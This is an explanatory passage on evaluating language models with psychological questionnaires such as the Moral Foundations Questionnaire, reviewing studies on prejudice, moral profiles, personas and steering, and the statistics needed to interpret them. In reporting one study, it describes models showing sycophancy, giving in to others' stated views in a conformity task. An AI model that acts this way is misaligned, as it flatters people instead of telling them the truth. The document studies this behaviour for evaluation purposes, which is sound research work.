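It is easy to test the wrong construct, because many behaviours seem relevant. The manager who tells model X to hide a dangerous fault is a suitable test, because care and authority conflict. They wouldn't conflict if the manager asked it to keep quiet about next month's prices, since nobody gets hurt either way. A single situation is also a weak test of a broad construct, because many other things affect any one decision. As with questionnaire items, varied situations are more useful than repeats of the same one, so the researcher should vary the products, dangers and managers.

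In realistic tasks, the model writes its own reply. Multiple-choice dilemmas are easier to score, but they have much the same format as the questionnaire. If a model tends to pick the last option or the most socially approved one, its questionnaire ratings and its choices in the dilemmas may agree for that reason alone.

The researcher needs a written rule to score free replies reliably. For example, a reply might count as a warning only if a customer who read it would know about the danger. Two people should apply the rule to a sample of replies, as with refusals. The models also have to differ in how often they warn the customer. If they all do so 98% of the time, no questionnaire can predict which of them will do so more often.

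Choosing the criterion in advance protects against chance findings. A researcher who tests the scores against ten independent criteria, all unrelated to the scores, has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant correlation at the usual 5% level.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used the MFQ and two tests of prejudice. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has separate scales for hostile sexism (the belief that women try to control men) and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection). On the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, respondents judge, for example, whether Black Americans would be as well off as white Americans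 if they tried harder. Each model answered every item in a separate conversation, and they ran each test five times.

The researchers first measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording every item. People also change some answers when the wording changes, so the researchers gave both versions to 150 Americans and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. Most models were about as consistent as these people.

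Reversing the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 98% of its answers to the sexism test when only the punctuation at the end of the prompt changed, but just 19% when the options came in reverse order. That test has six options, so a respondent who picked at random would keep about 17%. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers to the racism test, as would happen if it always picked the option in the same position. On the MFQ, Llama 3.1 8B kept 40% and Llama 3.1 70B kept 72%. The measure is strict, because a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 0 to 5, but option order still strongly influenced some models' scores.

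### What 17 models can show

In people, racism and sexism tend to go together, respect for authority goes with benevolent sexism, and concern for fairness goes with less hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' scores, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. They concluded that the tests relate to one another as theory predicts.

Seventeen models are very few for that conclusion. To get an approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* between *n* respondents, a researcher first converts it to

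*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For 0.47 and 17 models, *z* is 0.51 and its standard error is 0.27. The interval for *z* runs from −0.01 to 1.03, which converts back to correlations from −0.01 to 0.78. The intervals for the other two correlations are −0.06 to 0.75 and −0.72 to 0.14, so all three include zero. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation assumes independent respondents and 13 of the 17 models come from three families.

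More precise correlations would still have another possible explanation. Training a model to reject offensive statements will lower its scores for both racism and sexism, even if the training changes nothing else the model does.

The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models and excluded only Centaur, because it didn't follow the task instructions. For sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative and ranged from weak to strong, so models with lower test scores tended to behave worse. For each of the five moral foundations, the correlation was negative or weakly positive.

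These findings need the same caution as the correlations between tests. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.50, so a questionnaire with that result could still be fairly useful. The interval excludes zero only for correlations stronger than about 0.50 in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 would require about 85 independent models. The study therefore doesn't support using these tests to predict behaviour, but for most of the constructs it can't show that the tests are useless.

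### How well the tasks matched the tests

A weak correlation may also result from a flawed criterion. Jung and colleagues chose realistic tasks with some basis in research on people, which is considerably better than comparing one questionnaire with another, but each task had its own problems.

To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. They counted words from five lists, three of them stereotypically male (such as "leader" or "brilliant") and two stereotypically female (such as "warm" or "hardworking"). For each list, they calculated the ratio of how often its words appeared in letters for the matching sex to how often they appeared in letters for the other sex, then averaged the five ratios. An average above 1 indicates stereotyped letters, and the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. However, one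 of the female lists contains "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman contains more of the listed words than an otherwise identical letter about a man. This raises the scores for a reason unrelated to sexism, and may raise some models' scores more than others.

In the behavioural task for racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to ten American cities. The score was the difference in average prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to the two groups. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.01, which is almost equal treatment. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose steadily with size, from 0.86 for the 7B model to 3.21 for the 72B one. A model that doesn't know which neighbourhoods are rich can't steer anyone towards them, so the task partly measures knowledge. Within a family, larger models also tended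 to score lower on the racism test. Size could therefore produce a negative correlation even if the test and the behaviour had no direct connection. A fairer comparison would use models of similar ability.

For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, some from an existing collection and others adapted from Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported a particular action, and a model's score for each foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice favored that foundation. The table's fourth column shows how many dilemmas separate the lowest-scoring model from the highest. The last column gives a rough estimate of the task's reliability, calculated from the published variation between runs.

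| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest and highest model | Difference in dilemmas | Reliability over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 to 0.46 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 to 0.57 | 8 | 0.81 |

The models' scores hardly differed, so small scoring errors could change their order. GPT-4o agreed with human coders on 88% of a sample of 100 replies, and a 12% error rate would mean about five wrong labels in 43 dilemmas. Many of these errors would affect all the models equally and cancel out, but some probably would not. GPT-4o could also label advice ambiguous, which counted as not siding with the foundation. A model that habitually presents both sides would therefore score low on all five foundations.

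Some dilemmas also fit the questionnaire poorly. In one, a family dog has bitten a neighbour's child, and the researchers counted advice to spare the dog as going against care. Yet one of the MFQ's care items is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. A model that strongly agreed with that statement might well advise sparing the dog, and so lose a point for care.

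Jung and colleagues suggest another reason for the mismatch. A blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the tests measure how well a model recognises openly stated prejudice, and a model with more safety training will score better without necessarily writing fairer letters.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If a questionnaire has reliability *r*ₓ and the criterion has reliability *r*ᵧ, psychologists estimate the correlation that error-free measures would have as

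corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*r*ₓ × *r*ᵧ).

Suppose care scores correlate at 0.20 with the rate at which models warn customers. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but the warning rate has a reliability of only 0.5 because the researcher used few situations. The corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.30, so measurement error had reduced the correlation by about a third.

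The correction multiplies the estimate and its interval by the same factor, so it can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. With 100 models, the interval around 0.20 runs from just above 0 to 0.38, and the correction raises the upper end to 0.57. The corrected figure is useful for the theoretical question of how closely concern for care relates to warning people, but anyone using this questionnaire to predict this warning rate has to rely on the uncorrected 0.20.

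For the moral dilemmas, the correction makes little difference if the only error is variation between runs. Loyalty was the least reliable of the five tasks. The variance of a single run around a model's average was about 0.0020, so the average of five runs has an error variance of 0.0004. The variance between models was about 0.0015, which gives a reliability of 1 − 0.0004/0.0015, or roughly 0.74. If the questionnaire were perfectly reliable, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.20 only to 0.23.

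But this reliability describes how similar the results would be if the models answered the same 43 dilemmas again. Another 43 dilemmas about loyalty might rank the models differently, and nobody has measured by how much. To support a claim about loyalty in general, researchers need the reliability across different sets of dilemmas, which is probably lower. They can estimate it by splitting the dilemmas into two random halves, correlating the models' scores on the two halves, and adjusting for the smaller number of dilemmas in each.

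The questionnaire's reliability needs similar care. If response bias has raised Cronbach's alpha, using that alpha in the formula treats the bias as part of the construct.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

When a questionnaire and a task cover different subjects, a disagreement between their results could come from either the format or the subject. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, largely avoided this problem by presenting the same 5,144 situations in three formats. Each model rated how close prepared responses were to its own thoughts, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote a free answer without seeing them. The researchers tested 35 versions of open models, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 without that training.

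The formats can give very different results, as they did for one situation involving a divorce. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it compared responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, the model recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

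Overall, though, ratings predicted choices fairly well. Only 17 versions gave enough readable ratings and choices for the comparison. All 17 chose their higher-rated response more often than chance in each of the four collections of situations. Ten also met stricter conditions the researchers had set in advance, including a minimum share of readable answers. A typical version among these ten chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

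The study is better known for a much weaker result. The models also answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the researchers compared how the ten Schwartz values ranked there and in the free answers. The median correlation across 14 versions was 0.037, which Didenko and colleagues cite as evidence of virtually no agreement. However, the questionnaire items do not correspond to the situations, and Chetvergov and colleagues call their own comparison descriptive.

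The values found in free text also depend on the program used to identify them. The main program found no value in 47% of the answers, and its ratings of individual answers correlated at only 0.31 with those of another program. A weak correlation between the questionnaire and the free text may therefore reflect poor scoring of the text as well as a real difference in values. When Chetvergov and colleagues had people label 200 answers, some programs matched the human labels much better than others, but the people agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.41).

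Ratings and free answers agreed better on the order of values when they concerned the same situations, with a median correlation of 0.43 across 17 versions. The corresponding figure for ratings and choices was 0.73. The better agreement with free answers is encouraging, but it may come from general habits, because the values in a model's free answer to a situation were only slightly closer to its ratings for that situation than to its ratings for another one chosen at random.

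The researchers also paired each model's own free answer with the prepared responses. All 17 versions with enough data preferred their own answers, with a typical preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the prepared response) to 1 (always the model's own). Choices between prepared responses, like the fixed replies that Song and colleagues scored by probability, may therefore leave out what a model would actually say. The position of an option also affected the choices of all 18 versions with enough data, by up to 16 percentage points, so multiple-choice criteria, like questionnaires, need to be run with the options in both orders.

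### Questions about a specific behaviour

Most of the negative evidence concerns broad constructs. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han and colleagues, found that models' answers to personality questionnaires were coherent but did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. Broad personality traits also predict specific behaviour poorly in people, with correlations rarely above about 0.20, so several of the same researchers asked whether the problem lay in the models or in the questionnaires.

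*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people's attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control over the action shape their intention, which predicts what they do. The questions name the action and the setting. For example, respondents report whether they intend to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether they see themselves as cautious. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

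The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments measured sycophancy, or giving in to the views of others. The honesty task examined how confident a model said it was in its answers. An association test measured implicit bias, such as linking social groups with stereotypes.

The researchers tested each model under 54 conditions, which differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy that the questions described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across these conditions, then averaged the correlations. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average was 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 without the implicit-bias task, which is within the range found in people. Under identical conditions, only three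 of the 88 correlations between a broad trait and a task were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign.

The first two columns of the table show the correlation between answers and behaviour. For the other two, the researchers compared runs in the same conversation with runs in separate conversations under matching settings, and calculated how closely answers and behaviour corresponded.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
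|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the scores and the behavior came from separate conversations, the correlation between them disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. It was already weak for the card game, and its decline there was not significant. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.75 to 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 to 0.66). Among the other nine, Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

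The last column suggests why. A model's answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements, but its behaviour was not. When questions about a policy were in the same conversation, they seem to have led the model to follow that policy. Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, presumably because it comes from training, and confidence in the honesty task was also partly stable. In those two tasks, the same features of the model may shape both the answers and the behaviour.

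For implicit bias, however, the stable link was between a stronger reported intention to avoid bias and more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this result and treat it as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Still, a buyer who took the answers at face value and ranked the conditions by their stated intention to be fair would tend to choose the more biased ones.

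Giving the models personas did not restore the link between their scores and their behaviour. The researchers used 30 character descriptions, which made the models' answers more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. However, none of the nine models regained a clear positive correlation, and the average for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a conscientious character may therefore find that it describes conscientious behaviour more consistently but does not behave more conscientiously.

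This is the best evidence that language models' answers can predict what they do, and it is also a good reason to keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. But it offers only limited support for moral profiles, because the tasks did not measure moral values and the specific questions predict behavior by giving up on measuring a broad construct. A researcher could ask model X whether it intends to warn customers about dangerous faults when a manager forbids it. The answer might predict warnings better than the MFQ does, but it would reveal little about model X's concern for care in other situations.

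Writing questions specifically for models isn't enough either. Contreras used such questions in a June 2026 study of 25 models, and the average correlation between scores and human ratings was only 0.09. For verbosity, a very concrete trait, it was 0.40.

### Differences between models and the choices of one model

These studies disagree partly because they tested different things, and a questionnaire can pass any one test and fail the others. Jung and colleagues asked whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower scores. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a model's behaviour changes along with its answers when the conditions change. Chetvergov and colleagues asked whether a model's rating of a response predicts whether it chooses that response.

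An invented example with two models shows how. The first row for each model gives its results with the plain prompt, and the second gives them when the prompt tells the model to respect the company's chain of command.

| Model | Prompt | Care score | Customers warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Plain | 4.5 | 60% |
| X | Chain of command | 3.5 | 40% |
| Y | Plain | 3.5 | 90% |
| Y | Chain of command | 2.5 | 70% |

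Within each model, a drop of one point in the care score goes with a drop of 20 percentage points in warnings. The score can therefore help a developer predict how a new prompt will affect model X. But model Y warns more customers than model X does under both prompts, despite its lower scores, so a hospital that chose the model with the higher care score would get the one that gives fewer warnings. With only two models, this reversal could easily be chance, but the same pattern can occur with any number of models.

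A questionnaire can also fail to separate models but give the right answer for each of them. All 16 models that Jung and colleagues compared sided with care more often than with authority. A questionnaire that also put care first for every model would have been right all 16 times, even if the size of the difference in its scores were unrelated to the size of the difference in behaviour. Such a match would be weak evidence about priorities, because the dilemmas for the two foundations were different and may not have been equally hard. It would also be easy to achieve, since anyone could have made the same prediction without giving the models a questionnaire.

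A researcher should therefore compare a questionnaire's predictions with the best guess available without it. When comparing models, a researcher without the scores would guess that each one behaves like the average model, so the scores have to predict how models differ from that average. For a single model, the researcher would guess its usual behaviour every time. If model X warns customers in 90% of cases, that guess is right 90% of the time, and a questionnaire is useful only if it helps to identify the other 10%.

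The sample has to match the question as well. To predict differences between models, a researcher needs many separately developed models, each with one score and one behaviour rate. To predict model X's choices, the researcher can study model X alone but needs many situations, and must test the prediction on situations not used to develop it. The result holds for model X in situations of that kind, and a new version of the model needs a new test.

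## Reading a model's moral profile

Most people who come across a model's moral profile see only a radar chart and a sentence such as "the model is liberal", not the ratings or prompts behind them. They can easily misread the chart even if they treat it only as a summary of the model's answers and don't use it to predict behaviour.

### Height and shape

A profile's height is the average of its scores, and its shape is how far each score lies above or below that average. A tendency to agree raises every score on the MFQ, so it mainly affects the height. Readers can usually learn more from the shape.

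In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models. Without a persona prompt, each model rated every item ten times. The table shows three of the resulting profiles, the average of all 15, and the scores of the politically moderate Americans in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's sample, converted to the same 0–5 scale.

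| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 3.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 2.56 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 3.11 |
| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 2.86 |

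GPT-4o Mini scores higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on all five moral foundations, but their profiles have very similar shapes. In both models, care and fairness average about 1.7 points more than the other three foundations. GPT-4.1 has nearly the same overall score as Claude Haiku 4.5, but its profile has a very different shape, since care and fairness average 3.1 points more than the other three.

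A radar chart exaggerates differences in average score, because the area of the figure grows roughly with the square of the scores. GPT-4o Mini's average is 44% higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's, but its figure covers about twice the area. It also helps to check which score the centre represents, because the lowest possible score on the MFQ-2 is 1, and a chart that starts at 0 makes every profile look fuller.

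### Error bars, missing answers and the human sample

Error bars can show variation between runs or between items, and captions don't always make clear which. Costa and colleagues describe theirs as variation between repeated runs, and give Llama 4 Scout's care score as 4.12 ± 0.82. But the standard error of ten runs averaging 4.12 on this scale can't exceed about 0.64. The 0.82 probably shows variation between the six care items, which is more useful for a claim about similar items but doesn't mean the model's answers were erratic.

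The same results include a care score of 2.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by far the lowest of the 15, but this score may rest on very few valid answers. The model's error is exactly zero for three foundations, and its fairness score is 3.00 ± 1.00, which is what two rated items would give if one received a 2 and the other a 4. Costa and colleagues don't report the number of valid answers behind each profile, so readers can't calculate bounds for the missing ones. This makes the profile unsuitable for comparisons, where the low care score would make the model look indifferent to suffering.

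A profile can also look human because the model's ratings don't depend on the questions. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared six open models with 1,282 Norwegians. They used the two catch items, one that attentive respondents should rate low and one they should rate high. About 92% of the Norwegians passed, but three of the models failed badly. Yet these three scored close to the Norwegian averages on every foundation, because their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale whatever the item was about.

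For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured the distance from the Norwegian average as

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the model's five scores, *μ* is the human averages and Σ describes how people's scores vary together. A difference counts for less in directions in which people differ a lot from one another. When Andersen and Dichas averaged the results for the normal and reversed answer scales, Gemma 4 had a *d*² of 3.65 and Qwen3 14B one of 6.26.

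For comparison, a respondent who scored at the midpoint of the scale on every foundation would have a *d*² of about 3.8, calculated from the published averages and correlations. This is almost the same as Gemma 4's. The Norwegians' own *d*² averages 5, because there are five foundations. A low *d*² therefore shows that a profile is close to the Norwegian average, and most real people's profiles are not that close.

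The choice of human sample also matters, though it makes little difference here. The Norwegian scores are sums from 6 to 36. Dividing them by six and subtracting 1 converts them to a 0-to-5 scale, giving 3.45 for care, 3.50 for fairness, 2.60 for loyalty, 2.67 for authority and 2.33 for purity. All five are within a quarter of a point of the moderate Americans' scores, but other populations may differ much more.

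### Where the studies agree

In 14 of the 15 profiles that Costa and colleagues published, all except Claude Sonnet 4.5's, care and fairness both score higher than loyalty, authority and purity. Gemma 4 has the same order in Norwegian, but the two Qwen3 models that passed the attention check with the normal scale rate purity about as highly as care or fairness.

Studies of concrete cases have produced similar results. They use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of someone breaking a moral rule, and respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of these vignettes to 21 models and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty,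 authority and purity as less wrong. The difference was largest for loyalty.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six models rate each of 90 vignettes five times on a scale from 0 to 4. Fairness violations received the highest average rating, 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50. The models' overall average ratings ranged from 2.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.69 for DeepSeek V3. Gemini's ratings of the loyalty vignettes hardly agreed from one run to the next (a reliability of 0.05), so differences between its individual loyalty ratings mean almost nothing.

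Purity scores lowest on the MFQ, but loyalty scores lowest in the vignettes, where purity scores are fairly high. The items' content probably explains the difference, since the MFQ covers chastity and one of the vignettes describes a man having sex with a frozen chicken.

A shared habit of giving socially approved answers could explain why care and fairness come first, since nearly everyone approves of kindness and fair treatment. The order can't be explained by a shared preference for high numbers. The agreement between studies is good evidence that models tend to answer in this order, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

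### Moral principles and concrete cases

If a model rates fairness as very important, it should presumably also judge cheating to be wrong. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) by giving models the MFQ and 68 vignettes. They called a model hypocritical if its judgement of a concrete case conflicted with its rating of the same value in the abstract. For example, it might rate fairness as very important but judge it acceptable for a runner to take a shortcut to win a marathon. They used "inconsistency" for conflicts within the MFQ or within the vignettes.

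Nunes and colleagues tested four models on two instruments. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument compared with people, but their answers to the two instruments conflicted. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave no valid results, so the study's conclusions cover only the first two models and may not hold for the others.

"Hypocrisy" suggests pretence, and Nunes and colleagues accept that deception is probably a poor description of what models do. The study also compared two kinds of rating, and rating a vignette isn't behaviour, so its result is closer to an inconsistency between two questionnaires than to evidence that models break their own rules. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model's MFQ score describes how it judges particular cases.

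The result is compatible with later studies, which found a similar order on both instruments. Models as a group can rate fairness highly on both even if the models with the highest MFQ fairness scores aren't the ones that judge cheating most severely.

### "The model is liberal"

The average profile of the 15 models looks liberal because care and fairness score well above the other foundations, as they do among American liberals. The gap is 1.9 points, compared with 0.9 for moderate Americans. Kirgis also describes his results as showing a liberal slant.

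But the models may have the same priorities as the moderates, with answers that cover more of the scale. We can calculate the profile this would produce by taking each of the moderates' five scores, subtracting the moderates' average, multiplying the result by 1.9 and adding the models' average of 3.11.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates, stretched | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 1.67 |
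| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

The models' scores closely match those of the stretched moderates. The models score lower on loyalty and authority, as liberals might, but higher on purity.

A single respondent's profile can be expected to look somewhat stretched next to a group average. If half of a group rates an item 5 and the other half 1, the average is 3, although nobody chose 3. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has no such disagreement to average out. A fairer test would compare the model with individuals and count how many liberals, moderates and conservatives have a gap as large as the model's.

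Researchers could test the vignette results for stretching by plotting each model's ratings against the human averages, one point per vignette. If the points follow a single steep line, the model is using more of the scale. If the loyalty vignettes lie below the line, it really does judge disloyalty more mildly. In Kirgis's results, people gave some blame for breaking mere social conventions, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, while most of the models gave almost none, which hints at stretching.

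Calling a model "liberal" also implies that the foundations vary together as they do in American politics, and in Kirgis's data they only partly did. Models that judged disloyalty severely also tended to judge disobedience and impurity severely, as the theory predicts. But how severely models judged harm was not strongly related to how severely they judged unfairness, and it was related to how severely they judged disobedience and impurity. Kirgis suggests that developers' efforts to prevent toxic output may explain this. To call a model liberal, a researcher would also need evidence outside the questionnaire, such as the positions it takes when users ask about taxes or immigration.

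### "The model cares more than people do"

This claim compares one absolute score with a human average, so it depends on the height of the profile as well as its shape. The models' average care score is 0.74 points above that of moderate Americans, and about two-thirds of this gap (0.49 points) remains after subtracting each group's height. Among the 15 models, GPT-4o Mini gave every care item the highest rating, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only slightly above the human average.

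The direction of the scale also affects scores. Gemma 4's care score was 4.78 on the usual Norwegian scale but about 4.2 when the researchers reversed the numbers. Both are well above the Norwegian average of 3.45, so a tendency to choose high numbers does not fully explain the model's higher scores. Kirgis's results, which come from different questions and a different human sample, also support this conclusion.

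It is therefore reasonable to say that many models rate care items higher than the average person does. Saying that they care more would require evidence that the ratings reflect concern for others at all, as well as measurement invariance between people and models, which nobody has shown for the MFQ. Many people also have care scores as high as these models'. Gemma 4's average over the two scale directions is about one and a half standard deviations above the Norwegian mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points among the Norwegians.

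### "The model changed its values"

In Costa and colleagues' study, the purity score fell from 2.55 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.35 for V3.1, while care, fairness and loyalty hardly changed. This is weak evidence of a change in values, because the drop is only about twice its standard error, and with five foundations to compare, one difference of that size is not very surprising. A better analysis would compare the two versions item by item, since both rated the same six statements, and repeat the comparison with other wordings. If the drop appears on most purity items and in most wordings, it is fair to say that the new version rates purity lower.

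Differences between languages need the same care. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four now-outdated models 100 times in each of eight languages. Scores in English, French, Spanish and Russian generally differed from those in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. The table shows how the average score changed from the first group of languages to the second, before and after subtracting the change in height.

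| Model | Height | Care | Care, adjusted | Equality | Equality, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.36 | +0.48 | +0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.18 | +0.08 | +0.53 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.44 | −0.84 | −0.39 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.24 | +0.21 |

Llama's care score fell by almost half a point, but its average over all six scales fell by about as much, so care kept its position relative to the other scales. The equality scores appear to rise in two models and fall in the other two. After the adjustment, they rise in all four, which suggests that equality became relatively more important in the second group of languages.

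The overall drop in three of the models may have nothing to do with values, because a phrase such as "describes me extremely well" can sound stronger in one language than in another. Aksoy's significance tests treat every run as independent, although each group contains only four languages. As a result, even GPT-4o-mini's loyalty difference of 0.07 points counts as significant. The prompt also forbade disclaimers and words such as "cannot", which may have hidden differences in refusals between languages.

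A model may also understand some languages less well. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages and used native speakers' judgements as the standard. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English but only 0.32 in Hindi. An unusual Hindi profile could therefore reflect poor comprehension.

Farid and colleagues gave the models the MFQ too, but only as a supplementary check, because they doubt that direct answers to questionnaires reveal stable values. They also note that their chart of MFQ scores still comes from an earlier set of languages, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence about the final six languages.

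### Personas and steering

Persona prompts can change a profile more than switching models does. Costa and colleagues gave each model 100 short persona descriptions. One described a traditionalist who believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December, and it raised the average authority score from 2.55 to 4.58. That increase of 2.03 points is larger than the 1.60-point gap between the highest and lowest of the 15 models without a persona. A devoted football fan persona raised loyalty to 4.74, and a sceptical statistician persona lowered care to 2.91. A profile is therefore incomplete if it names the model but not the prompt.

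Costa and colleagues also measured how stable each model's answers were within a persona, defining robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 108, an average standard deviation of about 0.01, while Grok 4 reached 3.3, or about 0.30. High robustness means only that a model gives similar ratings each time it gets the same prompt, which every model would do at a low enough temperature. It doesn't mean that the model keeps the same values across personas.

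Naming a culture in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model reproduce that culture's moral profile. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to open models with prompts for 19 cultures. Llama 3.1 8B's profiles differed less between cultures than people's do. Mistral 7B's profiles differed from the human ones in height, meaning the overall level of the scores, whichever culture the prompt named.

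Andersen and Dichas had more success with a Norwegian persona, which reduced Gemma 4's *d*² from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3 14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. The persona contained no scores, but it described a person with a "moderate" moral outlook. That word alone may have pulled the ratings towards the middle, and so towards the Norwegian average. Giving the models a moderate persona from another country would help show whether the reduction came from the word or from the persona being Norwegian.

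They also changed the models' internal activity directly. They calculated the difference between a model's activity on a sentence about loyalty and on one about betrayal, then added that difference while the model answered. In Gemma 4, this raised loyalty by 5.7 points on the 6–36 scale, but it raised authority (8.4) and purity (5.9) more. When they pushed the model towards betrayal instead, loyalty rose slightly and *d*² fell from 5.42 to 1.87, lower than with the Norwegian persona, because the profile had become flatter and so closer to the average. A fall in *d*² is therefore poor evidence that a model has taken on a population's values.

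### Which six scales the MFQ-2 has

Papers disagree about what the MFQ-2 measures. Aksoy lists care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, while Münker lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Both cite Atari and colleagues (2023), whose questionnaire has the scales Aksoy lists and no liberty scale. Münker may have taken liberty from the vignettes, which include it, or from proposals to add it to the theory.

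Münker may have scored the items correctly and only described them wrongly. But anyone who applied the wrong list would have to label as "liberty" six items that measure something else. Before using a published MFQ-2 profile, a reader should check in the paper's code or item list which six items make up each scale.

Merging equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, as Farid and colleagues do in one analysis, also loses information. In Aksoy's first group of languages, GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.59 on equality and 4.00 on proportionality, and the combined score of 3.29 describes neither. Merging them also makes comparisons with the original MFQ misleading. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score on the original MFQ is 95% of the way up the scale, while its equality score on the MFQ-2 is 40% of the way up. A reader who treated the two scales as the same could think the model's values had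 changed when only the questionnaire had.

### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

Someone looking at GPT-4.1's profile might write: "GPT-4.1 is a liberal model that cares more about harm than people do and has little respect for authority." The sentence turns ratings into political views and feelings, and it omits the prompt and the human sample. The data support a narrower sentence:

A 2025 study gave GPT-4.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in English, with no persona and one order of answer options. The model rated the care and fairness items about 3.1 points higher on average than the loyalty, authority and purity items. Among politically moderate Americans, the difference was 0.9 points.
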